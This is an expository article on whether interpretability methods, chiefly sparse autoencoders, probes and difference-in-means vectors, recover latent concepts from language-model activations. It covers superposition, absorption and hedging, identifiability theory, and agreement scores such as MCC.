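# Testing whether concept-extraction methods recover latent concepts

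## Concepts, features and the methods that extract them

Concept-extraction methods turn the internal state of a neural network into numbers meant to represent concepts, such as the tense of a sentence or the language of a passage. They belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so the intermediate steps of its computation have no labels. An extraction method produces candidate concepts, with or without names, and researchers then have to test whether they are right. "Alignment" here means agreement between what the method extracts and the concepts themselves, rather than whether an AI system shares human values.

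A latent concept is a variable that helps to generate the data but does not appear in it directly. For example, the tense of a sentence affects several of its words but is not recorded separately in the text. Activations are the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position (in a language model, a word or piece of a word). An extractor is any method that maps activations to features, and a feature is one coordinate of its output. The literature often also uses "feature" for the concept inside the network, which is awkward when testing whether the two coincide.

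### Concepts as directions

Most extractors rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, state it as an approximation. Each concept has a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector a is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

a ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_d w_d

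Here w₁ is the direction of the first concept, c₁ is its strength in the current input, and d is the number of concepts. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current popularity in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that the format suits neural networks because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

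It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a direction for one concept is no evidence that another concept has one. Whether a concept appears to be a direction can also depend on how it is worded. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white only 62 to 75% of the time, but "my" stones from "your" stones 99% of the time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses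 that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Even where concepts are directions, there may be too many for all of them to be perpendicular. A layer with 768 coordinates has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues showed in small trained networks that a layer can hold more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little. They called this superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of storable concepts can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear map must be able to read each one.

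In a simple example, Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Each vector could represent a concept, such as "is in French", "mentions a dog" or "is a question". To read a concept, we take the inner product of the activation with that concept's vector and replace any negative result with zero.

- If the text is in French and nothing else applies, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½. After the cut they are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
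- If the text is in French and mentions a dog, they are ½, ½ and −1. The reading names the correct two concepts, at half their strength.
- If all three apply equally, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for a text to which none applies. No method of reading could tell the two apart.

Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once, a condition known as sparsity. Superposition also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. If the French direction lies along the first coordinate, that coordinate is 1 for French and −½ for each of the other two concepts, so it varies with all three. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because two perpendicular directions rotated by 45 degrees also mix on every neuron, even though they do not overlap.

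### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can look for a dictionary of directions in which every activation has a short description. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this without concept labels. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use, it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

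f = σ(E(a − c) + b)

â = D f + c

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

The encoder matrix E and the function σ turn the activation a into a list of features f, most of them zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and the decoder adds up these columns, weighted by the features, to produce the reconstructed activation â. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize the loss. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, S(f), penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L0 is the average number of features active on one input.

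The list f is usually much longer than a. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Researchers hope that each column of D is the direction of one concept.

The main variants change how training limits the number of active features, or what the features must reconstruct. The L1 version uses a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and penalizes the sum of all feature values, which also shrinks the values of features that should be active. TopK, from Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each input. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so one input may use a single feature and another more than eighty. In a JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum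 and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*), each feature has its own learned threshold, and the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their values. Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) must reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first few features, then a longer list, then all of them, which pushes general concepts into the first features. A matching-pursuit SAE (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025) has no separate encoder and picks features one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what the earlier picks left unexplained.

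Researchers have not settled on a single best sparse autoencoder (SAE) variant. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

### Neurons, probes and other extractors

Researchers using an SAE first find parts of the network and then name them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this order reverse engineering and contrasts it with concept-based interpretability, where researchers start with a list of concepts and look for parts of the network that correspond to them. Unlike reverse engineering, concept-based interpretability requires examples labelled for each concept on the list.

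The simplest extractor takes a single neuron as a feature. It needs no training or labels, although working out which concept the neuron tracks may need both. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which single neurons in the Pythia language models detected French text. Switching off one such neuron raised prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron in a large model can evidently be a good detector without the model depending on it much.

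A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept. It fits a direction w and an offset b so that, for an activation vector a, w·a + b is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, cites a probe that separated true statements from false ones across a range of topics, which its inventors took as a "truth direction" in the model. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. Many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights.

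A difference-in-means vector takes even less computation. It is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. The feature is the inner product of a new activation with this vector. The method needs the same labels as a probe but estimates only the two averages, so it misses any concept that changes the spread of the activations without changing their average.

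Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, build concepts into the network during training. One layer must predict a set of labelled concepts, and the network must compute its answer from those predictions. A bird classifier, for instance, would first predict wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from them. In its original form, the method needs concept labels throughout the training data. It also produces a new network, so it does not show what an existing one has learned.

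### Splitting, absorption and hedging

SAEs escape the need for labels, but they go wrong in ways that have become familiar enough to have names.

Feature splitting occurs when one concept is spread over several features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give the example of a small SAE that has a feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Splitting is not always a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and considered the pair easy enough to use.

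Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature does not fire on some inputs where its concept is present, because a more specific feature fires instead. In an SAE trained on a small model of children's stories, a feature for female words and names covered "she", "girl" and "Sue" but not "Lily", which had its own feature. Absorption happens because it can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "female name" and "Lily" are two perpendicular directions of length one, both present at strength 1. Two accurate features then give an L1 penalty of 2. If the column for "Lily" instead points along the sum of both directions, that feature can reconstruct the same activation alone, with a penalty of about 1.4 when columns must have length one. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty gives a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.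 Their main example is a feature for words beginning with S that does not fire on "short".

Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few features to represent each concept separately, and one feature mixes correlated concepts. For example, if an SAE has room for "rain" or "umbrella" but not both, the best single feature points mostly at rain and slightly at umbrellas, because the two often occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) reproduced this in *Feature Hedging* by training a single-feature SAE on data with two concepts. One concept was present in a quarter of the inputs, and the other appeared in a fifth of those inputs and in no others. The trained feature contained the rarer concept at about a quarter of the weight of the common one.

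Ignoring the offsets, a feature that points exactly at the common concept misses the rarer one completely in 5% of inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the feature by the observed amount lowers the error to about 0.038. This time the reconstruction term causes the mixing, and a higher sparsity penalty did not remove it in this experiment.

Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging, although Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso still measured some hedging at 65,536 features, the widest they tried. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka training cut absorption on a first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05, but the short lists of features at the front of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, and they show more hedging. A network may also merge correlated concepts itself, in which case a mixed feature describes the network correctly but does not match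 the concepts that generated the data.

### What the loss leaves out

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. Neither accuracy nor sparsity measures agreement with concepts, and an SAE can do well on both without finding any concepts. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that gives every possible activation its own feature. This SAE would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per input, but it would have no structure.

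Makelov and colleagues found a less extreme case, which Shi and colleagues recount. The data had exactly two underlying features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. So when a wide SAE splits a concept into many parts, we cannot tell from the loss alone whether those parts exist.

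Comparing features directly with concepts requires ground truth, which is an independent record of the concepts present in each input. A language model trained on ordinary text doesn't come with such a record. The comparison also requires a definition of a match. Several different sets of concepts may explain the same activations equally well, and identifiability is the question of whether the data and one's assumptions single out one of them.

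## What recovering a latent concept means and when it is possible

A feature recovers a concept if its value follows the concept's value, apart from differences we agree to ignore. To test for recovery, we must decide which concepts count and which differences to ignore. We also need some reason to think recovery is possible.

### From concepts to features

Recovery involves a chain of four sets of variables:

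z → x → a → f

Here z is the list of latent concepts with their values, x is the data (for a language model, a text), a is the activations and f is the features. An unknown process turns z into x, the network turns x into a, and the extractor turns a into f. If each step is a function, we can combine them and write f = h(z). Under the definition of identifiability in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), the extractor identifies the concepts if h belongs to a class of transformations that we have agreed to treat as harmless.

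Each step from concept to text to activations to extracted feature can lose information. A writer's irony may leave no trace in the words, the activations may not encode a trace that is in the words, and the extractor may miss information that is in the activations. A mismatch between a feature and a concept does not show which step caused it.

Recovering a latent concept can also mean recovering either the variables that generated the data or the variables the network uses to compute its output. These often coincide, because tracking whatever shaped the text helps a network predict it. But representing a concept that makes no difference to its predictions does not help the network. The network may also merge correlated concepts, and then the extracted features cannot match both sets of variables. Researchers can use labels on the data to test whether features match the generating variables.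 To find out which variables the network uses, they have to change something inside it and observe the output.

### Three equivalence classes

The differences that a test ignores form an equivalence class, and three such classes are standard. Suppose a product review has two concepts, positivity z₁ and formality z₂, each measured on a continuous scale where zero is neutral.

| Class | Example of f | Features for z = (1, 0) | Features for z = (0, 1) |
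|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (−3z₂, 2z₁) | (0, 2) | (−3, 0) |
| Elementwise nonlinear | (z₂³, tanh z₁) | (0, 0.76) | (1, 0) |
| Invertible affine | (z₁ + z₂ + 1, z₁ − z₂) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

The strictest class allows only reordering and rescaling. Each feature is proportional to one concept, but the features' order, units and signs are arbitrary. An elementwise nonlinear map also keeps one concept per feature but may stretch the scale unevenly. We could still rank reviews by positivity, but doubling the feature would not mean doubling the concept.

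An invertible affine map keeps all the information, but single features no longer correspond to single concepts. In the example, the first feature is 2 both for a positive review of neutral formality and for a formal review of neutral tone, so naming it after either concept would be wrong. A linear probe can undo the mixing, but it needs labels to determine which combination of the features to take. Here z₁ is half of the two features' sum minus 1. Scores also correspond to different classes of maps, so a high score can mean recovery in one sense but not in another.

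These definitions assume as many features as concepts, but an SAE usually has far more features than we have concepts to compare them with. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition by asking whether some subset of the features recovers some subset of the concepts, and ignoring the remaining features. This extension doesn't cover feature splitting, where several features together determine a concept but no single feature equals it.

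### The level of description

Every definition so far presupposes a list of concepts. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to show that several lists can be equally correct. A current flows through a resistor, and sensors measure four quantities: the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. Two constraints on four quantities leave two degrees of freedom, so R and V can be calculated from T and I. For example, a resistor of 100 ohms at 20 °C with α = 0.004 per degree has a resistance of 110 ohms at 45 °C, and a current of 0.1 amperes then requires 11 volts.

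The reverse also holds: R and V determine T and I. An extractor with features for R and V therefore loses no information, but it fails under all three equivalence classes when compared with the list (T, I), because V is a nonlinear function of both T and I. Having a feature for V is not an error either, even though V is redundant once I and R are known. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level depends on what we want to do with the representation and cannot be determined from the representation alone. Language has many such redundancies. For example, we can describe the form of an English verb by a single variable with four values (accept, accepts, accepting, accepted), by four yes-or-no variables, or by the six contrasts between pairs of forms.

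### Why recovery needs assumptions

Even with the level of description fixed, the data may not determine the concepts. The simplest case is two independent concepts that each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. A scatter plot of their values is a round cloud. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with the same spread. Any linear mixture of the old coordinates is also a linear mixture of the new ones, so we can't recover the original axes from such mixtures, however much data we have.

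*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews this problem and its classical solution, which is to assume that the concepts are not Gaussian. Suppose each concept is either on (1) or off (0). The plot now consists of the four corners of a square, and only the original axes give independent coordinates. Rotated coordinates are dependent. For example, if z₁ − z₂ is 1, then z₁ + z₂ must also be 1. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for axes that give independent coordinates and recovers the concepts up to reordering and rescaling.

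This solution works only if the mixing is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that with nonlinear mixing, independence no longer determines a unique answer. For example, the heights and weights of a group of people can be described by each person's height and the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, and the two together determine weight, so they could be the two independent concepts behind the data. But weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight could also be those concepts. Both pairs explain the data perfectly, and each pair is a mixture of the other.

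*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) states the result in a form that applies directly to extractors. For any set of two or more independent concepts with continuous distributions, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps that leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. An extractor that separates the original concepts therefore mixes up the new variables, and vice versa. Both sets generate the same data with the same probabilities, or "look the same", as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) puts it, so an extractor that uses only the data has no basis for selecting one set over the other.

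Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image data sets with known concepts. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, so recovery may still be possible when the process has a known structure. Joshi and colleagues list several kinds of structure that are enough for nonlinear methods, including temporal order and additional observed variables. SAEs rely on linear mixing and sparse concepts. We need to know whether a language model's activations are a linear mixture of concepts before asking whether sparsity is enough.

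### What next-token prediction puts into the activations

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a linear mixture from the way language models are trained. They treat text as the product of discrete latent concepts, such as topic or tense. The concepts generate both the context x and the next token y (a word or piece of a word):

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

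The sum runs over all combinations z of concept values. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, and different combinations may produce the same text. The main restriction is that the context can affect the next token only through the concepts.

A language model predicts the next token from its last-layer activation a(x) for the input x and an output vector u(y) for each token y. It computes the inner product a(x)·u(y) for every token, exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. Liu and colleagues assume that training has succeeded completely, so the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The derivation has three steps.

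1. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) = log p(y | z) + log p(z | x) − log p(z | x, y) for every combination z.
2. We average this equation over all combinations, giving each one the weight p(z | y). The left side does not depend on z and stays the same. On the right, the first term becomes a constant for each token. The second becomes a weighted sum of the log-posteriors log p(z | x), which are the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. The third becomes a remainder.
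3. We subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The total in the model's formula cancels, which leaves

a(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)) = Σ [p(z | y) − p(z | y₀)] log p(z | x) + constant − remainder

Each token thus gives one linear equation for the activation. If the differences u(y) − u(y₀) point in enough independent directions (the diversity condition), we can solve the equations for a(x):

a(x) ≈ A log p(z | x) + b

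Here log p(z | x) is the list of log-posteriors, one for each combination of concept values. The activation is a linear mixture of these log-posteriors, not of the concepts' own values.

The approximation is good when the remainder is small. Liu and colleagues show that the remainder is at most about 2·TV·|log ε| + δ. Here ε is the probability that, given the context and next token, the concepts differ from their most likely combination. TV measures how much the probabilities of the concepts change when we exchange one token for another without knowing the context, and δ limits the corresponding change in log-posteriors when we do know the context. All three have to be small, and TV has to shrink faster than |log ε| grows. But the matrix A contains the same differences between tokens that TV measures, so when TV shrinks, the signal shrinks along with the remainder. The bound therefore limits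 the absolute size of the error but not its size relative to the signal.

The result is also weaker than recovery up to an invertible affine map. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁷ (about 134 million) combinations, while an activation has a few thousand coordinates, so A compresses the log-posteriors and cannot be inverted without further assumptions. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a more convenient version, with one group of log-posteriors per concept instead of one entry per combination. This version holds only if the context almost determines every concept, which is a strong assumption when the context is only the first few words of a sentence.

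### Evidence about a concept and its true value

Under the theorem, a perfect feature would represent the log-odds of a concept given the text so far, rather than the concept's actual value. Suppose a text begins "They put the cups", and sentences in such contexts turn out to be in the past tense 90% of the time. The log-odds of the past tense are then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. They would be 0 at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.99. A model that predicts perfectly would represent 2.2 after "cups" even if the text continues "on the table every morning", which puts the sentence in the present tense.

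So the target is what the context reveals about the concept, which may differ from the concept's true value. Even an ideal feature will mismatch the true tense in one out of ten such cases, and these errors don't come from the extractor or the network. A feature that is twice as active may reflect stronger evidence for the concept rather than twice as much of it.

A linear probe fit by logistic regression also estimates log-odds, and Liu and colleagues use this to connect several forms of the linear representation hypothesis. If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept and the context makes the concepts clear, their activations differ along a fixed direction. This would explain why arithmetic with "king" and "queen" works in word embeddings. A linear classifier should then be able to predict the concept from the activations, and its weights should respond only to that concept's direction.

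They tested the last prediction with 27 concepts for which other researchers had collected pairs of words, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "April" and "avril". For each concept, they took the average difference between the activations of its pairs as the concept's direction, and trained a classifier. The inner products between the 27 normalized directions and the 27 normalized classifiers were close to an identity matrix, with high values only where direction and classifier belonged to the same concept. The pattern appeared in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. This agrees with the theory, but the pattern would be likely even if the theory were wrong, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that defined the directions, and unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

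### Scoring sparse autoencoders against log-posteriors

The theory suggests a way to evaluate SAEs. If a feature stands for one concept, it should be linearly related to that concept's log-posterior, which a supervised probe can estimate. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE, each with 32,768 features, on last-layer activations of Pythia models. They ran the 27 sets of word pairs through each SAE, exponentiated the features to turn log-probabilities into probabilities, and correlated them with the probes' estimates. They then used an algorithm to match each concept to a different feature, maximizing the total correlation. The score is the average correlation over the 27 concepts, and a perfect score is 1.

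| Type of SAE | Pythia-1.4b | Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| BatchTopK | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| p-annealing | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Structured | 0.752 | 0.771 |

A p-annealing SAE changes its sparsity penalty during training. The structured SAE, which Liu and colleagues propose, adds a second set of feature values that may vary together, because real concepts depend on each other. Its lead over the p-annealing SAE is about 0.01, which is within the variation between repeated training runs. Both are clearly ahead of the other two.

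The averages combine concepts with very different scores. On Pythia-1.4b, the best SAE reached 0.989 for the step from pronouns to possessives ("he" to "his"), but none exceeded 0.54 for the step from "small" words to "big" ones, such as "brief" to "long". The pronoun score comes from only four word pairs, and with 32,768 features to choose from, a feature can easily fit those eight words by chance.

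An SAE may also describe the data at a different level from the 27 concepts, which include all six contrasts between the four forms of a verb. An SAE with exactly one feature for each form would describe English verbs sensibly, but the scoring requires a different feature for each contrast, so at least two contrasts would have to be matched with features unrelated to verbs. A score below 1 therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has missed anything.

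*Concept Component Analysis* extends the theory and changes the extractor. In an ordinary SAE, a feature value of zero means that the concept is absent. If the feature is a log-posterior, zero means that the concept is certainly present, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Liu and colleagues therefore use a linear encoder with a normalization step and apply the sparsity penalty to approximately exponentiated features. The best variant scored about 0.70 to 0.80 across Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models, against 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The gap is hard to interpret, because p-annealing SAEs had scored 0.74 and 0.76 in the 2025 experiments on two of the same Pythia models. Classifiers trained on few examples from each of 113 other data sets often did better with the new method's features than with SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant.

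### How many dimensions the network needs

The derivation from next-token prediction assumes that the network can express the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study what happens when its activations have too few dimensions. In their model, the data determine the concepts, and the probabilities of the labels y (for a language model, these would be the next tokens) depend on the concepts through a matrix W:

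p(y | z) = softmax(Wz)

The rank of W, written n′, is the number of independent combinations of concepts that matter for the prediction. The activation has m dimensions.

If m is at least n′, every optimal network has activations of the form Az + ν(z). Az is linear in the concepts and contains all the information needed for the prediction. ν(z) can be any function of z, but it lies in directions that don't affect the output. A probe might find a concept there, which is one way a concept can be readable without being used. If m is smaller than n′, the optimal network is generally nonlinear, and the concepts can no longer be recovered up to a linear map.

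Zhou and Klindt checked the threshold in simulations with n′ = 8. A nonlinear network predicted better than a linear one with 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, and both predicted almost perfectly with 8 or 10. A third theorem gives conditions under which each neuron matches exactly one concept, up to reordering and positive rescaling. It requires that m = n′ = n, where n is the total number of concepts, that the concepts follow exponential distributions, and that activations are non-negative, with a preference for small activations. A language model with more concepts than dimensions does not meet these conditions.

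For that case they give a result based on sparsity. It depends on the spark of the matrix that mixes the concepts, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If at most k concepts are active at once and the spark is greater than 2k, no two sets of concept values produce the same activation, and searching for the sparsest explanation finds the right one.

The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why the condition is needed. Any two of the directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. If only one concept is active at a time, the condition holds, because 3 is greater than 2. With two active concepts, it fails. For example, "French" plus "mentions a dog" gives the same activation as "question" with a value of −1, which is a sparser explanation. If we know that concepts cannot be negative, the correct explanation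 is again the sparsest. This is one reason extractors with non-negative features can succeed where sparsity alone is not enough.

### Whether a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts

Even when a unique sparse explanation exists, an SAE may not find it, because its encoder is too simple to search for the sparsest explanation of each activation.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. If concepts are active independently of each other, and overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimize the loss. But two of the paper's examples show that the features can be wrong even with the true directions.

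In the first example, the second and third concepts have opposite directions, and the concept values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes the first concept the most active instead of the second. Both sets of values produce exactly the same activation, so the mixing loses information that no extractor could restore. Cui and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure of the SAE.

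The second example uses three directions at 120 degrees and concept values of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of the loss is again unavoidable, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation. But a search for the sparsest non-negative explanation would have found (0.4, 0.2, 0), which has two active concepts, while the SAE kept only one. The SAE's simple encoder causes the remaining loss.

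Neither problem arises when only one concept is active on each input. Cui and colleagues prove that as the probability of each concept being active approaches zero, the true directions give exactly the right features, and that with equal numbers of features and concepts no other solution is as good. This condition is very demanding. If a model has 10,000 concepts and each is active on one input in a thousand, an average of ten are active on each input. To make overlaps rare, each concept would have to be active on far fewer than one input in 10,000. By comparison, the TopK SAEs in Liu and colleagues' evaluation used 32 features on every input.

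Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several concepts to be active at once. They collect the activations of many tokens in a matrix X and write it as

X = HV

Each row of V is the direction of one concept, and each row of H contains the concepts' strengths for one token. The strengths are non-negative and mostly zero. Without further conditions, many pairs of H and V give the same X. Chen and colleagues propose a training method that adjusts each feature's offset until the feature is active about as often as intended. They prove that the method recovers every direction in V under certain conditions.

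The guarantee from Chen and colleagues covers the training process itself, whereas the theorems of Cui and colleagues describe the minimum of the loss and don't establish whether training reaches it. Both guarantees require the data to come from the assumed model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues showed that a refined version of the method produced more consistent features than TopK, but they could not show that these features were the right ones.

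*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) focuses mainly on consistency. Because the true concepts are unknown, it defines a weaker property that researchers can measure. It calls an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same feature values, up to order and sign. If two runs disagree, at least one of them has not found the true concepts. But runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the hedging experiment with a single feature, the direction with the lowest error was a mixture of two concepts, so repeated runs could all learn that mixture.

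Stable directions do not guarantee stable features either. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries of directions for which two different encoders reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. A known remedy is the restricted isometry property. It requires that for every sparse list of feature values f, the reconstruction Df is about as long as f itself:

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

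In effect, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular. Nobody can verify this for a real SAE, because even one with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time allows about 10¹⁰⁹ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for combinations that occur in the data, where each combination contains all the features active on either of two inputs. They prove that this weaker condition makes the feature values nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Two features that always appear together would violate the second requirement. They report that SAEs trained in practice satisfy the weaker condition.

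δ can also help detect absorption. In the earlier example, the direction for "Lily" had absorbed the direction for "female name", which gives the two columns an inner product of about 0.71. If both features occur in the data, δ is then at least about 0.71.

### Which assumptions we can check on a language model

Some of these assumptions concern the network or the SAE, which we can examine directly, but others concern the concepts, which we do not know.

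| Assumption | Where it is needed | Can we check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of tokens differ in enough independent directions | Liu and colleagues | Yes, from the model's weights |
| Predicted probabilities equal the true ones | Liu and colleagues | No, since the true probabilities of text are unknown |
| Context and next token almost determine the concepts | Liu and colleagues | Only for concepts with labels |
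| The activation has at least n′ dimensions | Zhou and Klindt | No. We know m but not n′ |
| The spark of the true directions is greater than 2k | Zhou and Klindt | No, since it requires the true directions |
| Almost never more than one active concept | Cui and colleagues | Not directly, but it is implausible for text |
| Non-negative, sparse strengths | Chen and colleagues | No |
| Nearly perpendicular directions among features that occur in the data | Nelson and colleagues | Yes, on a trained SAE |

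Researchers choose the number of active features in an SAE, so this number cannot be used to confirm the assumption that the concepts are sparse.

Assumptions that fail only slightly may still be useful. In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study models in which parts of the data should be independent given the latent variables, but are not quite. They prove that the error in the recovered variables grows at most in proportion to the size of the violation. Their setting differs from next-token prediction, where the corresponding assumption is that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. A name that recurs in a text violates this assumption, unless we count every name as a concept. Applying a similar bound to a language model would require estimating the size of such violations, which again requires knowing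 the concepts.

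## Scores for agreement between features and concepts, and how they mislead

Researchers measure recovery with several scores, and a perfect value means something different for each. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on recovering latent variables and found that 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 used R² and 2 used DCI, which has since grown into a family of scores called DCI-ES. Work on SAEs also uses F1, a standard score for classifiers.

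| Score | What it compares | What a perfect score implies |
|---|---|---|
| MCC from activations | Values of single features and single concepts | Recovery up to reordering and rescaling |
| MCC from directions | Columns of an SAE's decoder and the true directions | The right directions, but not necessarily the right feature values |
| F1 | Whether a feature fires and whether a concept is present | The feature fires exactly when the concept is present |
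| R² | Values of each concept and a linear prediction from all features | Every concept is a linear function of the features |
| DCI-ES | How well probes predict the concepts, and which features they rely on | Depends on which scores in the family are perfect |

### Matching features to concepts by correlation

The first form of the MCC needs the values of all features and all concepts on the same samples. We compute the correlation between every feature and every concept, match each concept to a different feature, and average the absolute correlations of the matched pairs:

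MCC = (1/d) max Σ |corr(zᵢ, f_π(i))|

Here d is the number of concepts, π is the matching, and the maximum is over all possible matchings. Correlation does not depend on units, and the absolute value removes the sign, so the score tests for recovery up to reordering and rescaling. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) explains why the maximum is necessary. If an extractor recovers two independent concepts perfectly but lists them in reverse order, comparing features with concepts in the order listed gives an average correlation of 0. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) still uses it.

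The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying all of them. Taking the highest correlation first can give a worse one. Suppose feature 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with the first concept and 0.8 with the second, while feature 2 has 0.8 and 0.1. If we start with the 0.9, we have to match feature 2 to the second concept, and the average is 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm matches feature 1 to the second concept and feature 2 to the first, for an average of 0.8.

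*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matches each concept with the feature that correlates with it most, even if two concepts then share a feature. In the example, both concepts would be matched with feature 1, and the MCC would be 0.85. Two papers can therefore report different MCCs for the same features if only one of them allows sharing.

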